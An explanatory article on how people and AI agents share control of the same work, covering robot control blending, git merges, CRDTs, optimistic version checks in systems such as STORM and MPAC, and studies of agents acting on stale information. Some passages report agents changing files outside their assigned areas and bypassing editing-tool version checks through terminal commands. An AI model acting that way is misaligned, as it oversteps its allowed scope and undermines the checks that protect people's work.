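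### BlenDAgger

*BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) returned to blending as a way to train robots, adapting HG-DAgger. The person still decides when to step in, but the robot keeps contributing during the correction and later trains on the blended actions. It compares its current action with the person's and adjusts its share separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, without inferring a goal.

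The share depends on how closely the two actions agree in direction (*S*, from −1 to 1), how familiar the situation is from the robot's training data (*C*, from 0 to 1) and how hard the person is pushing (*M*, from 0 to 1). The target for the robot's share is

α = *f*(*S*) · *f*(*C*), where *f*(*w*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*w* − *M* − 0.5)))

The following values, calculated from this formula, show how it behaves.

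| Person's push (*M*) | Direction compared with the robot's (*S*) | Familiarity (*C*) | Robot's target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle (0.2) | Same (1) | High (1) | 91% |
| Gentle (0.2) | Same (1) | Medium (0.5) | 11% |
| Medium (0.5) | Same (1) | High (1) | 25% |
| Full (1) | Same (1) | High (1) | Almost 0 |
| Gentle (0.2) | Opposite (−1) | High (1) | Almost 0 |

The last row is the obstacle example. When the person steers one way and the robot the other, the formula gives control to the person instead of averaging the two commands. The actual share of control moves halfway to its target at each time step, so the change is gradual. In one simulated task, the arm took a median of 0.20 seconds to follow the person's command closely, compared with 0.15 seconds under HG-DAgger and 1.15 seconds with a fixed equal split.

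Two of the researchers corrected a real robot over five rounds of training with each method, then let it work alone 20 times per task. The robot succeeded at putting a can in a cupboard in 70% of attempts after BlenDAgger and 40% after HG-DAgger, and at scooping almonds into a bag in 50% and 15%. These are differences of six or seven successes out of 20, but BlenDAgger was ahead in every round of both tasks. It also did better on two of three simulated tasks, with success rates of 27% against 19% at preparing coffee and 12% against 5% at thawing food in a microwave. Both methods leveled off at about 90% on the third task, picking up and placing an object.

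Blending itself seems to explain much of the improvement. After three rounds on the coffee task, the robot succeeded in 5% of attempts with HG-DAgger, 15% with a fixed equal split of control and 27% with the full formula. Changes of control were also 57% smoother, and the corrections stayed closer to movements the robot already knew. A person with full control may make clumsy corrections that the robot then learns to copy.

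Fourteen novices finished tasks faster with BlenDAgger and spent fewer time steps intervening, but they didn't find it smoother or less work. When Smith and colleagues trained the robot on the novices' corrections, BlenDAgger did better in three of four comparisons. Both methods, however, gained less from these corrections than from the researchers' own.

This challenges the case for traded control. BlenDAgger gives way when the person pushes harder or disagrees, which may be why it avoids the trouble that drivers had with DAgger's random switching. But a slow robot arm also tolerates mistakes better than a car does. The main results measure how well the robot later works alone, not how well it follows what the person wants during the task.

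### What carries over to software

Very little of the averaging carries over to software agents. Timeouts of 30 and 60 average to 45, which nobody asked for and which may still be too short for the slow requests. "Delete" and "keep" have no average, and most of a software agent's actions are like this. An agent either sends an email or doesn't, and half of one edit combined with half of another may not run.

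An agent that can't average two actions can still average each action's cost over what the person might want. Suppose the agent is clearing out a folder and finds an old report that the person has just renamed. The agent puts the chance that they still want it at 20%. If deleting a wanted report has a cost of 100 and keeping an unwanted one has a cost of 1, the average cost is 20 for deleting and 0.8 for keeping, so the agent should keep the report even though it is probably useless. Javdani and colleagues' robot chooses its movements with the same calculation. The robot can derive its costs from distances, but someone has to supply the costs of deleting a file.

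Oh and colleagues' rule is easier to transfer because it needs only a comparison between plans. An agent can list the person's plausible goals and work out its next step for each. If the step is the same in every case, it can go ahead. If the steps differ, it has reached a decision point and should let the person choose. In the timeout example, the agent can turn on detailed logging whatever the person thinks about slow requests. But if the person has just raised the timeout and the agent is about to set an overall deadline for three attempts, it may need to know whether they are willing to wait 180 seconds.

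An edit, like a push on the robot arm, can be evidence of what the person wants. If the agent learns that the person raised the timeout from 30 to 60, the edit suggests that they want slow requests to succeed, and a deadline of 90 seconds elsewhere would now defeat that purpose. The agent should act on that evidence as well as leave the edited line alone. Otherwise it is like the robot arm that yields to a push and then carries on as before.

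The warning about accidental corrections applies too. If the person's editor reindented the whole file when they saved it, the agent shouldn't conclude that they want every file reindented. It should learn from the part of the change that they most likely intended. The agent may also need to interpret several edits together, as *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) proposes for robots. For example, raising the timeout to 60 and then cutting the number of attempts from three to two suggests that the person wants to give each request more time without doubling the total wait. If the agent interpreted each edit separately, the person would seem to want more patience and then less.

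Software already offers signals of this kind. Oh and colleagues cite a typing interface that treats a backspace as a sign that its last guess was wrong, and learns from it. Undoing an agent's edit is a similar but less frequent signal. A robot receives new input many times a second and can correct a wrong guess before its arm has moved far, whereas a software agent may get a single edit and then act on its interpretation for an hour.

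Goals are also harder to list. Javdani and colleagues' robot had three objects to choose from, but a person editing a configuration file could have almost anything in mind. If none of the agent's explanations fits the edit well, even the most probable one may be wrong. Smith and colleagues mention robots that defer to the person when a task or goal is unfamiliar, and a software agent could do the same.

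Finally, the agent has to know which changes the person made. Javdani and colleagues could separate the joystick's signal from the arm's movement, but a file shows only the combined result. An agent that mistakes one of its own earlier writes for the person's edit will treat it as evidence for whatever it already assumed. Because blended control makes it less clear than traded control who made each change, the agent needs a record of who changed what before it can learn anything from the changes.

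## The case for separate copies that are merged later

If the person and the agent work on separate copies of the files, each copy has one author. Traded control also gives each action one author, but with separate copies the person doesn't have to wait for a handover. The agent can't overwrite the person's timeout of 60, because that value is in a file outside the agent's copy. When the agent finishes, the person reviews one set of differences and can accept it, ask for changes or throw the copy away.

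Separate copies also protect each party from the other's half-finished work. If the person is partway through a change and the program doesn't run, an agent testing its own work in the same folder would see failures it hadn't caused and might try to fix them. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes the same problem among agents that share a folder.

The best direct evidence for isolation is in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026). A manager agent divided a programming project among two or four other agents, which worked either in one shared folder or in separate copies. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model. The scores are percentages.

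| Task | One agent | Several agents, shared folder | Several agents, separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a research paper in code | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Writing a Python library | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

When the agents shared a folder, the manager assigned each one different files and warned them not to interfere with each other. This was less effective than giving them separate copies and, on the first task, less effective than using a single agent. But using separate copies cost about twice as much as a single agent on the first task and four times as much on the second. It also took longer, partly because the finished pieces had to be combined one at a time. No person took part, but a person is harder than an agent to confine to a list of files, so isolation may matter at least as much when a person is involved.

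### Branches, worktrees and cloud containers

In git, the version control system that most software projects use, a branch is a line of commits that can develop separately from the others. A folder holds the files of only one branch at a time, however, so two parties working in the same folder can still overwrite each other. A worktree is a second folder with its own files and branch that shares the project's history. The GitHub Copilot app starts each new session in a new worktree by default, according to GitHub's *What are git worktrees, and why should I use them?*

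A cloud container puts the copy in an isolated environment on another machine. OpenAI's *Prompting*, part of the Codex documentation, says that a local thread (a session with the agent) edits the files on the person's computer, while a cloud thread clones the repository and works on the clone. OpenAI advises users not to let two threads modify the same files. The same reasoning applies when a local thread modifies a file that a person has open in an editor.

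The copy can be out of date from the start. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code creates a worktree from the project's main branch on the remote server. If the person has raised the timeout from 30 to 60 but hasn't uploaded the change, the agent starts with 30. Another setting starts from the person's latest local commit, but that still leaves out uncommitted work. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that handles this better. It gives the agent a snapshot of the person's uncommitted work, then leaves that snapshot out of the merge so that the merge adds only the agent's changes.

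The separation can also be incomplete. Claude Code blocks the agent's editing tools from changing files in the person's folder, but it doesn't track which files a shell command writes, so a copy command could still overwrite one. Worktrees separate only the code, so two copies of a program may still share a database, and a test run in one can change data the other depends on.

### How a three-way merge works

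To combine the copies, git compares the person's version of each file, the agent's version, and their common ancestor, the last version the two shared. If only one party changed a passage, git keeps that party's version. If both changed it in different ways, git reports a conflict and someone has to choose.

| Line | Common ancestor | Person's version | Agent's version | Merged file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
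| Timeout | 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Logging | Basic | Basic | Detailed | Detailed |

The ancestor makes this possible. Comparing only the two current versions would show that one has 60 and the other 30, but not which one had changed. Since the ancestor also has 30, git can determine that the person changed the line and the agent didn't. Nothing made this comparison before the agent wrote at 10:03. If the agent had also changed the timeout, say to 45, git would have stopped and shown both values.

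Conflicts are common in agents' work. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, merged pairs of pull requests (proposed sets of changes) that were open in the same project at the same time. The merge failed for 19.8% of pairs by the same agent and 41.7% of pairs by different agents. In about a quarter of the conflicts, one side had edited a file that the other had deleted. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, tested whether 107,026 agent pull requests would merge into their target branches, which people may also have been changing, and found conflicts in 27.67%. The sample included only unmerged pull requests, so the rate for all agent work is probably lower.

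Git can report a conflict even when the changes are compatible. In an example from *MergirafSemi* (2026), two developers add unrelated functions at the same place in a file. Git reports a conflict because the lines overlap, although the program needs both functions. The opposite error, merging incompatible changes without reporting a conflict, is more dangerous because git gives no warning.

### The renamed function

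Suppose a program has a function called `load_settings`. The person renames it `read_settings` and updates every existing call. Meanwhile the agent, in its own copy, writes a new file that calls `load_settings`. Both copies work and pass their tests. The changes are in different places, so git merges them without a conflict, and the merged program contains a call to a function that no longer exists.

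da Silva, Borba and Pires (2022), in *Build Conflicts in The Wild*, describe a real case of this in an open-source Java project. One developer renamed a method while another added a call to the old name. The second developer saw that they had changed different files and merged the work, and the build (the step that turns source code into a runnable program) failed. Across 451 Java projects, da Silva and colleagues found 239 such build conflicts, of which 65.7% involved a reference to something that the other side had renamed, moved or removed. That is a small number for 57,065 merges, but the study could see only the conflicts that reached a public repository, and developers probably fix many on their own machines first.

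In Java, the build catches the mistake. In Python or Ruby, the program fails only when it reaches the bad call, which may be during a test or after release. The overall deadline of 90 seconds from the timeout example would be even harder to catch. If the agent sets it in its own copy, the merge combines it with the person's timeout of 60. The program builds and runs, but it stops halfway through the second attempt. Testing the merged version as well as each copy would catch the renamed function if a test reaches the call, but it would catch the deadline problem only if someone had written a test for slow requests.

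### Merging character by character

With a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, nobody has to resolve conflicts in the text. In a CRDT for text, every character has a permanent identity, and each edit refers to those identities instead of to line numbers, for example by inserting a 6 after one particular character and deleting another. The rules for combining edits give the same result whatever order the edits arrive in, so two copies that have received the same edits contain the same text.

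The merged text may still be wrong. Suppose the person changes the timeout from 30 to 60 while the agent changes it from 30 to 90, each by replacing the first digit. The CRDT deletes the 3 but keeps both new digits and the 0, so the merged timeout is 690 or 960 seconds, depending on how it orders the two insertions. Git would have reported a conflict instead of combining the two edits.

*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) presents a CRDT-based shared folder for coding agents. The agents can also claim files, message each other and look up who is working on what. The system rejects a claim on a file that another agent already holds, but it doesn't stop an agent from writing to the file anyway.

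In the main experiment, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had ten minutes to write a financial ledger program. Another instance of Sonnet rated the code from 0 to 1. Cho and Lee also ran the finished programs and checked ten basic functions, the first being whether the program started.

| Arrangement | Code rating | Functions working, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents in separate folders, newer file kept | 0.456 | 1.0 |
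| One agent | 0.544 | 3.7 |
| Two agents, shared CRDT folder only | 0.575 | 4.9 |
| The same, with instructions to collaborate | 0.588 | 4.7 |
| Full AgentRoom, with claims and messages | 0.669 | 5.1 |

A single agent also gave up more often than a pair. Across three models and four tasks, it abandoned 40 of 131 runs, typically leaving one stub file, while pairs in AgentRoom abandoned 5 of 94. The code rating fell to 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four.

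Cho and Lee conclude that explicit coordination matters more than the CRDT. The code ratings support this, but there were so few runs that the improvement from adding the coordination tools could be due to chance. In the test of working functions, the shared folder alone did almost as well as the full system. Much of the benefit may come simply from the agents seeing each other's files, or from two agents doing twice as much computing as one in the same time.

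The first row is weaker evidence against separate copies than it appears, because it tests a very crude way of combining them. When both agents had written a file with the same name, the system kept the newer one, so one agent's main server file replaced the other's, a lost update at the end of the task. Geng and Neubig's agents, which used git merges and had a manager to divide the work, did better in separate copies. Together, the two experiments suggest that isolation helps if the merge preserves both sides' changes and the parties aren't building the same thing twice.

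Neither kind of merge takes account of what the code means. Cho and Lee point out that if two agents insert incompatible definitions of a function at the same place, both stay in the file and the program no longer compiles. In one of their runs, agents defined the same four data types in two files with slightly different contents. In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) tested a similar system 600 times without a failed merge, but found conflicts such as duplicate declarations and mismatched types in roughly 5–10% of the 60 runs that were checked by hand.

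A CRDT doesn't automatically prevent the lost update at 10:03 either, because the agent wrote back a whole file. If the software compares that file with the version the agent read at 10:00, it finds only the change to the logging line and keeps the person's 60. If it compares that file with the current one, it also finds a change from 60 to 30 and applies it.

### What a separate copy can't do

Working in a separate copy postpones the problem of stale state until the merge. The agent's copy gets more out of date with every edit the person makes elsewhere, and the agent may spend an hour building on a function that the person has since removed. Large changes are also more likely to conflict. In Ogenrwot and Businge's data, the conflict rate was about 10% for pull requests that changed around 2 lines and nearly 30% for those that changed around 25. One remedy is to divide the work into small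 pieces and merge often. Geng and Neubig's agents submitted each piece when it was ready, and an agent whose work conflicted had to fetch the latest version and resolve the conflict itself. If the conflict were with a person's edits, the agent would have to choose between its own lines and the person's, and recover from having worked on an out-of-date repository.

The person also can no longer help by editing, because the agent doesn't see changes in the person's copy and so can't treat them as evidence of what the person wants. The person can instead send a message, or make the change in the agent's worktree, though then both are editing the same copy again.

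Some people don't find the arrangement worth the trouble. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports on 14 developers who ran several coding agents at once. Eleven divided up the code or the tasks so that the agents wouldn't touch each other's work, and many relied on version control. But one kept to a single branch because using several became confusing too quickly, and another let the agents overlap and resolved the conflicts afterwards.

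Outside programming, it is often impossible or impractical to work on a copy and merge it later. Geng and Neubig acknowledge that software is unusually well suited to their method because it comes with version control and tests. An agent can draft an email in isolation, but merging can't undo a sent email or a payment. A company can copy its customer database for an agent to practice on, but the live database keeps taking orders in the meantime, and the agent's changes eventually have to go into it. In the live database, a version check on each write protects the person's changes better than a copy made an hour earlier. If the person wants help with the windows open on their own desktop, a second desktop in the cloud won't have those windows, so the person and the agent have to share the same screen, mouse and keyboard.

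## The case for a shared workspace with checks on every write

When a person and an agent work in the same live files, the software around the model can protect the person's changes by checking a file's version before every write and rejecting the write if the agent last read an older version. The agent then has to reread the file before it retries.

In a shared workspace, the person can make a change without stopping the agent first, and there is no merge at the end. The person can also help by editing a file, because the agent sees the edit the next time it reads that file. The biggest advantage is that the protection doesn't depend on the model's memory, because the software can keep its own list of what the agent has read and when.

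### Sharing a live computer

Zhou and colleagues argue that an agent on someone's own computer can't assume it has exclusive control of the pointer, keyboard or front window, because the person may keep working. If the person fills in a form field, the agent might conclude that its own last action had worked and skip a step it still needed to do.

OpenGCUA's software therefore tries the least disruptive way of acting first. It starts with the accessibility interface, which lets a program press a button without moving the person's pointer. If that fails, it sends input to one window. It uses the real mouse and keyboard only as a last resort, after coordinating with the person. It ties each action to a specific window or browser tab, so the action doesn't land in whatever the person has just brought to the front.

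These measures prevent many collisions, but not all. A screen can still change before the agent clicks, and it has no version number to compare. Files and database records can have version numbers, so the case for checked writes is strongest for them.

### Checking at the end instead of locking at the start

The older way for several programs to share data is locking. A program locks the item it is using, and the others have to wait until it has finished. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, proposed doing without locks. In their method, a transaction (a group of reads and writes that belong together) has three phases:

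1. **Read.** The transaction reads what it needs and does its work on private copies.
2. **Validate.** The system checks whether any other transaction has changed something that this one read.
3. **Write.** If nothing has changed, the private copies replace the originals. Otherwise, the system discards them and the transaction starts again.

In the simplest version, a transaction *T* passes validation if

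writes(*U*) ∩ reads(*T*) = ∅

for every transaction *U* that finished writing after *T* began. In other words, nothing that *U* wrote is among the things that *T* read. The system lets only one transaction at a time validate and write, so no change can slip in between the check and the write. The result is then the same as if the transactions had run one after another.

The method is optimistic because it assumes conflicts are rare. In Kung and Robinson's example, two programs run transactions at the same rate, and each transaction uses one of *n* items at random. A lock would be needed only about once in every *n* transactions. A person and an agent working on the same task don't choose files at random, so they will collide more often, but most of their writes will still be to different files.

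Locks would be especially annoying for a person. Kung and Robinson point out that a transaction has to keep its locks until the end in case it has to be undone. If an agent locked the configuration file at 10:00 for an hour-long task, the person couldn't raise the timeout until 11:00. Under optimistic control, the person can save at any time, and the agent redoes its work if necessary.

Slow work fails validation more often, which is the weakness of this approach. *Concurrency Control in Database Systems* (2018), a summary of a 1981 paper that combined locking with optimistic control, explains that a long transaction is more likely to meet a conflict because more transactions finish while it is running. Suppose a person saves a file that the agent depends on once every 10 minutes on average, at random times. The chance of at least one save is about 3% in 20 seconds, 39% in five minutes and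 over 99% in an hour. An agent should therefore write in small steps, soon after reading.

A transaction can also fail repeatedly. Kung and Robinson propose rerunning it while blocking all other writes, which in effect temporarily locks the whole database.

### The timeout example with a version check

Here is what happens to the timeout if the software numbers each version of the file and checks the number before writing.

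| Time | Event | Version | Timeout | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent reads the file | 7 | 30 | Basic |
| 10:02 | The person changes the timeout and saves | 8 | 60 | Basic |
| 10:03 | The agent tries to write its copy of version 7, and the software refuses | 8 | 60 | Basic |
| 10:04 | The agent makes the logging change in version 8 and writes it | 9 | 60 | Detailed |

A refused write delays the agent by a minute, and none of the person's work is lost. The refusal is also how the agent learns that someone or something else has changed the file.

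### How STORM checks a write

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies optimistic control to coding agents that share one folder. In its system, STORM, every file has a version counter that starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each accepted write. When an agent reads a file through STORM's editing tool, the agent receives the file's contents and version number. STORM adds the file's name and version number to a list called the agent's read snapshot.

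When the agent tries to write, STORM checks every file in that snapshot, including those the agent isn't changing. The write is valid only if

version when read = current version, for every file in the snapshot

If the write is valid, STORM applies it and raises the file's counter. If not, STORM rejects it and sends the agent the target file's current contents. If that file has changed, the agent also gets the differences from the version it last read. STORM also lists the other files that have changed and how many versions behind the agent is on each. The agent can then revise its work without rereading everything.

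Two agents could still keep invalidating each other's writes. To prevent this, STORM gives a rejected agent a short reservation on the file so that it can try again.

STORM also lets agents share their intentions. Each agent writes a one-line comment above any block of code it changes, giving its name and the block's purpose. Other agents are instructed to preserve the comment and the block unless their own task requires a change.

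### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested STORM on 16 Python projects with most of the working code removed. The agents had to write the missing code so that each project's tests passed. A manager agent divided the work among up to four others, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The costs below are approximate totals, some calculated from the paper's cost per point.

| Arrangement | Average pass rate per project | Share of all tests passed | Cost |
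|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.4% | 20.7% | $66 |
| Shared folder, with instructions not to interfere | 65.4% | 24.0% | $185 |
| Separate worktrees | 63.8% | 24.6% | $212 |
| STORM without the comments | 70.9% | 26.6% | $213 |
| STORM | 82.5% | 46.2% | $292 |

The first measure gives every project equal weight, while a few large projects with thousands of tests dominate the second. STORM did best on both, though it cost more than four times as much as a single agent. Its lead over worktrees was largest in projects whose files depended heavily on each other, where its average pass rate was 70.9%, compared with 36.3% for worktrees. Geng and Neubig had found separate copies better than a shared folder governed only by instructions. These results weaken the case for separate copies, because a shared folder seems to work much better when the agents have more than instructions to rely on.

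But the version checks explain only part of the improvement. With the comments, STORM passed nearly 22 percentage points more of all the tests than worktrees did, but without them the gain was only 2 points. Knowing what the other agents were trying to do seems to have mattered more than checking writes. The two may also reinforce each other, since an agent whose write is rejected receives the current file with the other agents' comments in it.

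The results also varied by model. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, STORM beat worktrees on both measures, but a single agent had a higher average pass rate per project than STORM (75.3% against 70.5% for Qwen, and 65.2% against 63.2% for DeepSeek). Some projects went worse when divided among agents. On the chardet project, a single Sonnet agent passed 99.7% of the tests, while STORM passed 22.1%. When two Sonnet agents reproduced research papers in code, STORM scored slightly higher than worktrees (74.1 against 72.7).

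Many of the remaining failures came after STORM had accepted the writes. By Liu and colleagues' rough indicators, nearly all the failed runs included changes outside an agent's assigned area and changes to the same file that STORM accepted from different agents. A version check can confirm that an agent had current information, but not that the agents' changes work together.

### Rejections in MPAC and Claude Code

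*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that work for different people. Each change includes a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the contents) of the affected files before and after the change. If the "before" hash is out of date, the coordinator rejects the change with a stale-reference error, and the agent has to redo it on the latest version. In one demonstration, two Claude agents worked on the same login code. After one fixed a security bug, the coordinator rejected the other's attempt to remove duplicated code because it was based on the old files. The second agent then fetched the new files, redid its work and tried again.

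MPAC also has a mode in which agents change the shared files before declaring the change. A rejection may then come too late to prevent an overwrite, leaving someone to repair the damage.

Claude Code has a more lenient check. According to Anthropic, its Edit tool replaces one passage with another. The old passage must match the current file exactly, and it must appear only once unless Claude asks to replace every occurrence. If the file has changed since Claude read it, the edit can still go through as long as the old passage matches. The result includes a note that the file contains other changes, so that Claude can reread it before making edits that depend on them. If the passage no longer matches, Claude has to reread the file before editing it.

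In the timeout example, an edit to the logging line would succeed, leave the person's 60 in place and give the agent a note about the person's change. An edit that tried to replace the line "timeout: 30" would fail. STORM has the drawback of rejecting a write even when the other change was to an unrelated function in the same file. Claude Code avoids this, but it relies on the model to act on the note.

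Claude Code's Write tool replaces a whole file, so it has no old passage to match. Older Claude models must read an existing file before overwriting it, but newer ones can often overwrite a file they have never read. Anthropic's description of the tool doesn't mention a check for changes since the last read. In it, Anthropic also tells Claude to use Edit for partial changes, which matters because the original lost update came from rewriting the whole file.

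A tool that asks permission to edit a file also has to check the file again after the user agrees. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, an independent blog post, points out that another program can change the file while the user is still deciding. A check made before the permission request would miss that change.

### When the change is in another file

Checking only the file being written can miss a change that matters. A simple version check accepts the 90-second deadline calculated from the old timeout, because nobody else has touched the file the agent is writing.

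STORM would catch this because the configuration file is in the agent's read snapshot, and Kung and Robinson's validation would catch it for the same reason. The drawback is more unnecessary rejections. If the agent has read 40 files and the person corrects a spelling mistake in one of them, STORM will reject the agent's next write, whatever it is. A system could reduce these rejections by tracking which lines the agent had relied on, but Liu and colleagues note that line numbers shift after every edit. It is also hard to know which parts of what a model has read affected its decision.

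Even a full snapshot can miss a newly added file. Suppose the agent searches the project for uses of an old function, finds none and decides to delete the function. Meanwhile, the person adds a file that calls it. None of the files the agent has read has changed, so the deletion passes the check and breaks the new file. Database engineers call an item that appears in this way a phantom. To catch it, the software would have to record the search as well as the files, and repeat the search before the deletion.

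### When a command bypasses the editing tool

STORM checks writes made through its editing tool, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that agents can bypass these checks by changing files with terminal commands. STORM can detect these changes afterwards by comparing files, but it can't block them. It also doesn't stop two agents from running commands that affect the same files at once.

Claude Code has a related gap in its undo feature. It saves copies of files before the agent edits them, so that the user can rewind to an earlier point. But Anthropic warns that rewinding doesn't undo a terminal command's changes to a file unless Claude had already used its editing tools on that file. If a command overwrites the person's timeout, rewinding may not restore it.

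Telling the agent to use the editing tool isn't enough, because the agent sometimes can't use it. Claude Code's editing tools reject changes to files in certain older text encodings and return an error message with instructions to use a terminal command that preserves the encoding or ask the user about converting the file. Programs that the agent runs for good reasons, such as code formatters, also write files directly.

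A stronger system would check every write in the file system, whichever program made it. Another option, partly based on the separate-copies approach, is to run each command on a temporary copy and check its changes before applying them to the shared files. Neither option would help with a command that sends an email or changes a remote database. Those actions need a check at the service that receives them.

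### When the other writer is a person

Liu and colleagues built STORM for several agents, and Qian and colleagues designed MPAC mainly for agents working on behalf of different people. Neither experiment included a person editing files by hand alongside an agent. Much of the design should work for that case, but some of it needs to change.

First, people don't save their files through the agent's editing tool, so a version counter that rises only when that tool writes will miss their saves. The software can instead hash the file on disk just before the agent writes, which reveals a change no matter who made it. The agent's update can also be lost if the person's editor still holds an old copy when the agent writes, and the person then saves that copy. To prevent this, the editor must check for changes too.

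The agent should also do more of the extra work, because it can redo a rejected edit in seconds, while a person who has spent ten minutes on a paragraph won't want to start again. So it makes sense to reject the agent's stale writes but only warn the person about theirs. For the same reason, STORM's reservations would be a poor fit if they made the person wait. If an editor saves automatically while the person types, the workspace may repeatedly reject the agent's writes, so the agent would do better to work on something else until the person has finished with the file.

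That would also help with half-finished edits. Separate copies keep these away from the agent, but a version check can't, because the version number is current even if the person has saved only the first half of a change.

STORM's comments are harder to replace. Its agents explain every change because their instructions require it, and the manager tries to give them separate files. A person will rarely write a comment to explain a new timeout, and can edit any file at any time. STORM lost most of its advantage without the comments, so a person and an agent may benefit less from the same checks than the experiments suggest. The software could at least record which changes came from the person. MPAC requires every operation to be attributable to a particular person or organization, which would give the agent better evidence than an unexplained 60 in a file.

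Finally, a version check doesn't stop an agent that has read the person's 60 from changing it back to 30. Preventing that takes a separate rule about authority, such as requiring the agent to ask before it changes a line the person has just edited. MPAC provides for such a rule by letting a session specify who may settle a conflict and requiring a way to refer certain conflicts to a human.

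## Can an agent notice a change that nobody announces?

A version check catches an outdated snapshot only when the agent tries to write, which may be long after the person's edit. To find out sooner, the agent needs some other sign.

Elapsed time is the weakest sign of a change, because it makes one more likely without showing that it happened. A failed action or a surprising result is a stronger sign. If a test passed at 10:00 and fails at 10:30, something has changed, though the person may not have caused it. The agent sees a change directly only when it looks again and finds a difference from its snapshot, and it looks again only if it has a reason to. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of failures in long tasks, describes agents that miss real changes and agents that believe in changes that never happened, such as a page loading when it didn't.

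### Why old text looks current

The line "timeout: 30" looks the same in the prompt at 11:00 as it did at 10:00. Unless the software adds timestamps, the prompt doesn't show whether a minute or a week has passed between two messages. Treating the text as current is usually right because most files don't change during most tasks.

Rereading the file helps, but the old value stays in the prompt alongside the new one. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied what models do when a text contains several successive values of the same variable. When the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, a simple classifier could usually still recover the current value from the model's internal state, assigning it an average probability of 84.8%.

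The researchers traced this to attention, the mechanism a model uses to weigh the earlier parts of its text. If one current value and four old ones have equal attention scores, the old ones together get 80% of the weight. Repeating an old value near the question made the problem much worse, although labeling it as historical helped. An agent's own notes can have the same effect. If its plan mentions "three attempts of 30 seconds", the agent repeats the old timeout every time it restates the plan.

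In simple cases, stronger models such as GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly, even when the text contained 256 old values. But on logs of 2,048 linked warehouse or software-release operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 only 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when they received the final state directly. A current model should therefore be able to use the new value of a single timeout it has reread, but may lose track of a long series of changes that depend on each other. When a change is unannounced, the prompt doesn't contain the new value.

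### When to look again

An agent can't reread everything before every step, so it has to decide how long to rely on what it has already read. The following calculation is an illustration, not an experimental result.

Suppose changes arrive at random at an average rate *r*. Divide a period *t* into *n* short slices, each with a chance of about *rt*/*n* of containing a change. The chance that no slice contains one is (1 − *rt*/*n*)^*n*, which approaches *e*^(−*rt*) as the slices get shorter. So

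chance of at least one change = 1 − *e*^(−*rt*)

If acting on an outdated snapshot costs *L* and reading the file costs *c*, the agent should reread when

(1 − *e*^(−*rt*)) · *L* > *c*

If there are two changes an hour, missing one loses 10 minutes, and rereading takes 2 seconds, then rereading saves time on average once the chance of a change exceeds 2/600, or one in 300. The chance reaches that level about 6 seconds after the last reading. This result depends heavily on the numbers chosen.

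| Changes | Loss from acting on old information | Cost of reading | Reread if the snapshot is older than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 an hour | 10 minutes | 2 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 2 a day | 10 minutes | 2 seconds | 2.4 minutes |
| 2 an hour | 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 6.7 minutes |
| 2 an hour | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 3.2 minutes |

These limits apply when the agent is about to rely on the snapshot. It doesn't have to reread the file every 6 seconds while it works on something else.

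The calculation assumes that changes arrive independently at a steady rate, that missing any change causes the full loss, and that reading always reveals a change. Real edits come in bursts. Someone who has just saved a file will probably save it again soon. After a takeover, a change is almost certain, so the agent should always look. But many edits don't affect the agent's work. If only one change in ten matters, the 6-second limit rises to about a minute.

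A model can easily take 6 seconds to choose its next action, so in the first case it would have to reread before almost every write. Software can instead compare the file's hash with the one it recorded earlier, which takes a tiny fraction of a second, so it makes sense to check before every write. The calculation is more useful for things that take longer to check, such as a slow website or a question that the person has to answer.

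### Looking at the clock and ignoring it

In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents take elapsed time into account. In each test conversation, the agent had already used a tool to look something up, such as a share price or a published regulation. After a short, medium or long gap, the user asked a question that the earlier result might still answer. The agent could answer from that result or call the tool again. At least five people judged which was better in each case, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

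The score was the average of how often the agent called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it answered directly when they didn't. Guessing gives 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%, and with them, none scored above 65%. Timestamps made most models call tools more often whether or not people wanted them to, so the models didn't get much better at telling when a call was necessary. The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, as though more messages meant older information.

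A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few of the others. Further training on people's preferences greatly improved several small open models. All 18 models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents.

In newer experiments, most models check the time but don't always act on it. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a record of an appointment, such as a health check on May 6, with notes on how to prepare. The user returned to the conversation on a later date and asked how to plan the evening. The record didn't show whether the appointment had taken place.

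Once the appointment date had passed, the four models that showed their reasoning checked the clock in 105 of 112 conversations. Yet 42 of the 92 resulting answers that an automated judge could classify still treated the appointment as upcoming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this mistake in 20 of 24 answers and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 21. In a larger set of 346 answers, which included cases where the software supplied the date, 342 came with reasoning that placed the appointment in the past. In 116 of those 342, the model still told the user to prepare for it.

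Among 118 matched answers, putting the current date in the user's message reduced the number that treated the appointment as upcoming from 71 to 28. A note stating that the appointment's date had passed reduced it from 73 of 123 to none. But more than half of the answers with this note contained wording associated with a completed appointment. The models may often have assumed that the user had attended, though some of this wording may have been hedged.

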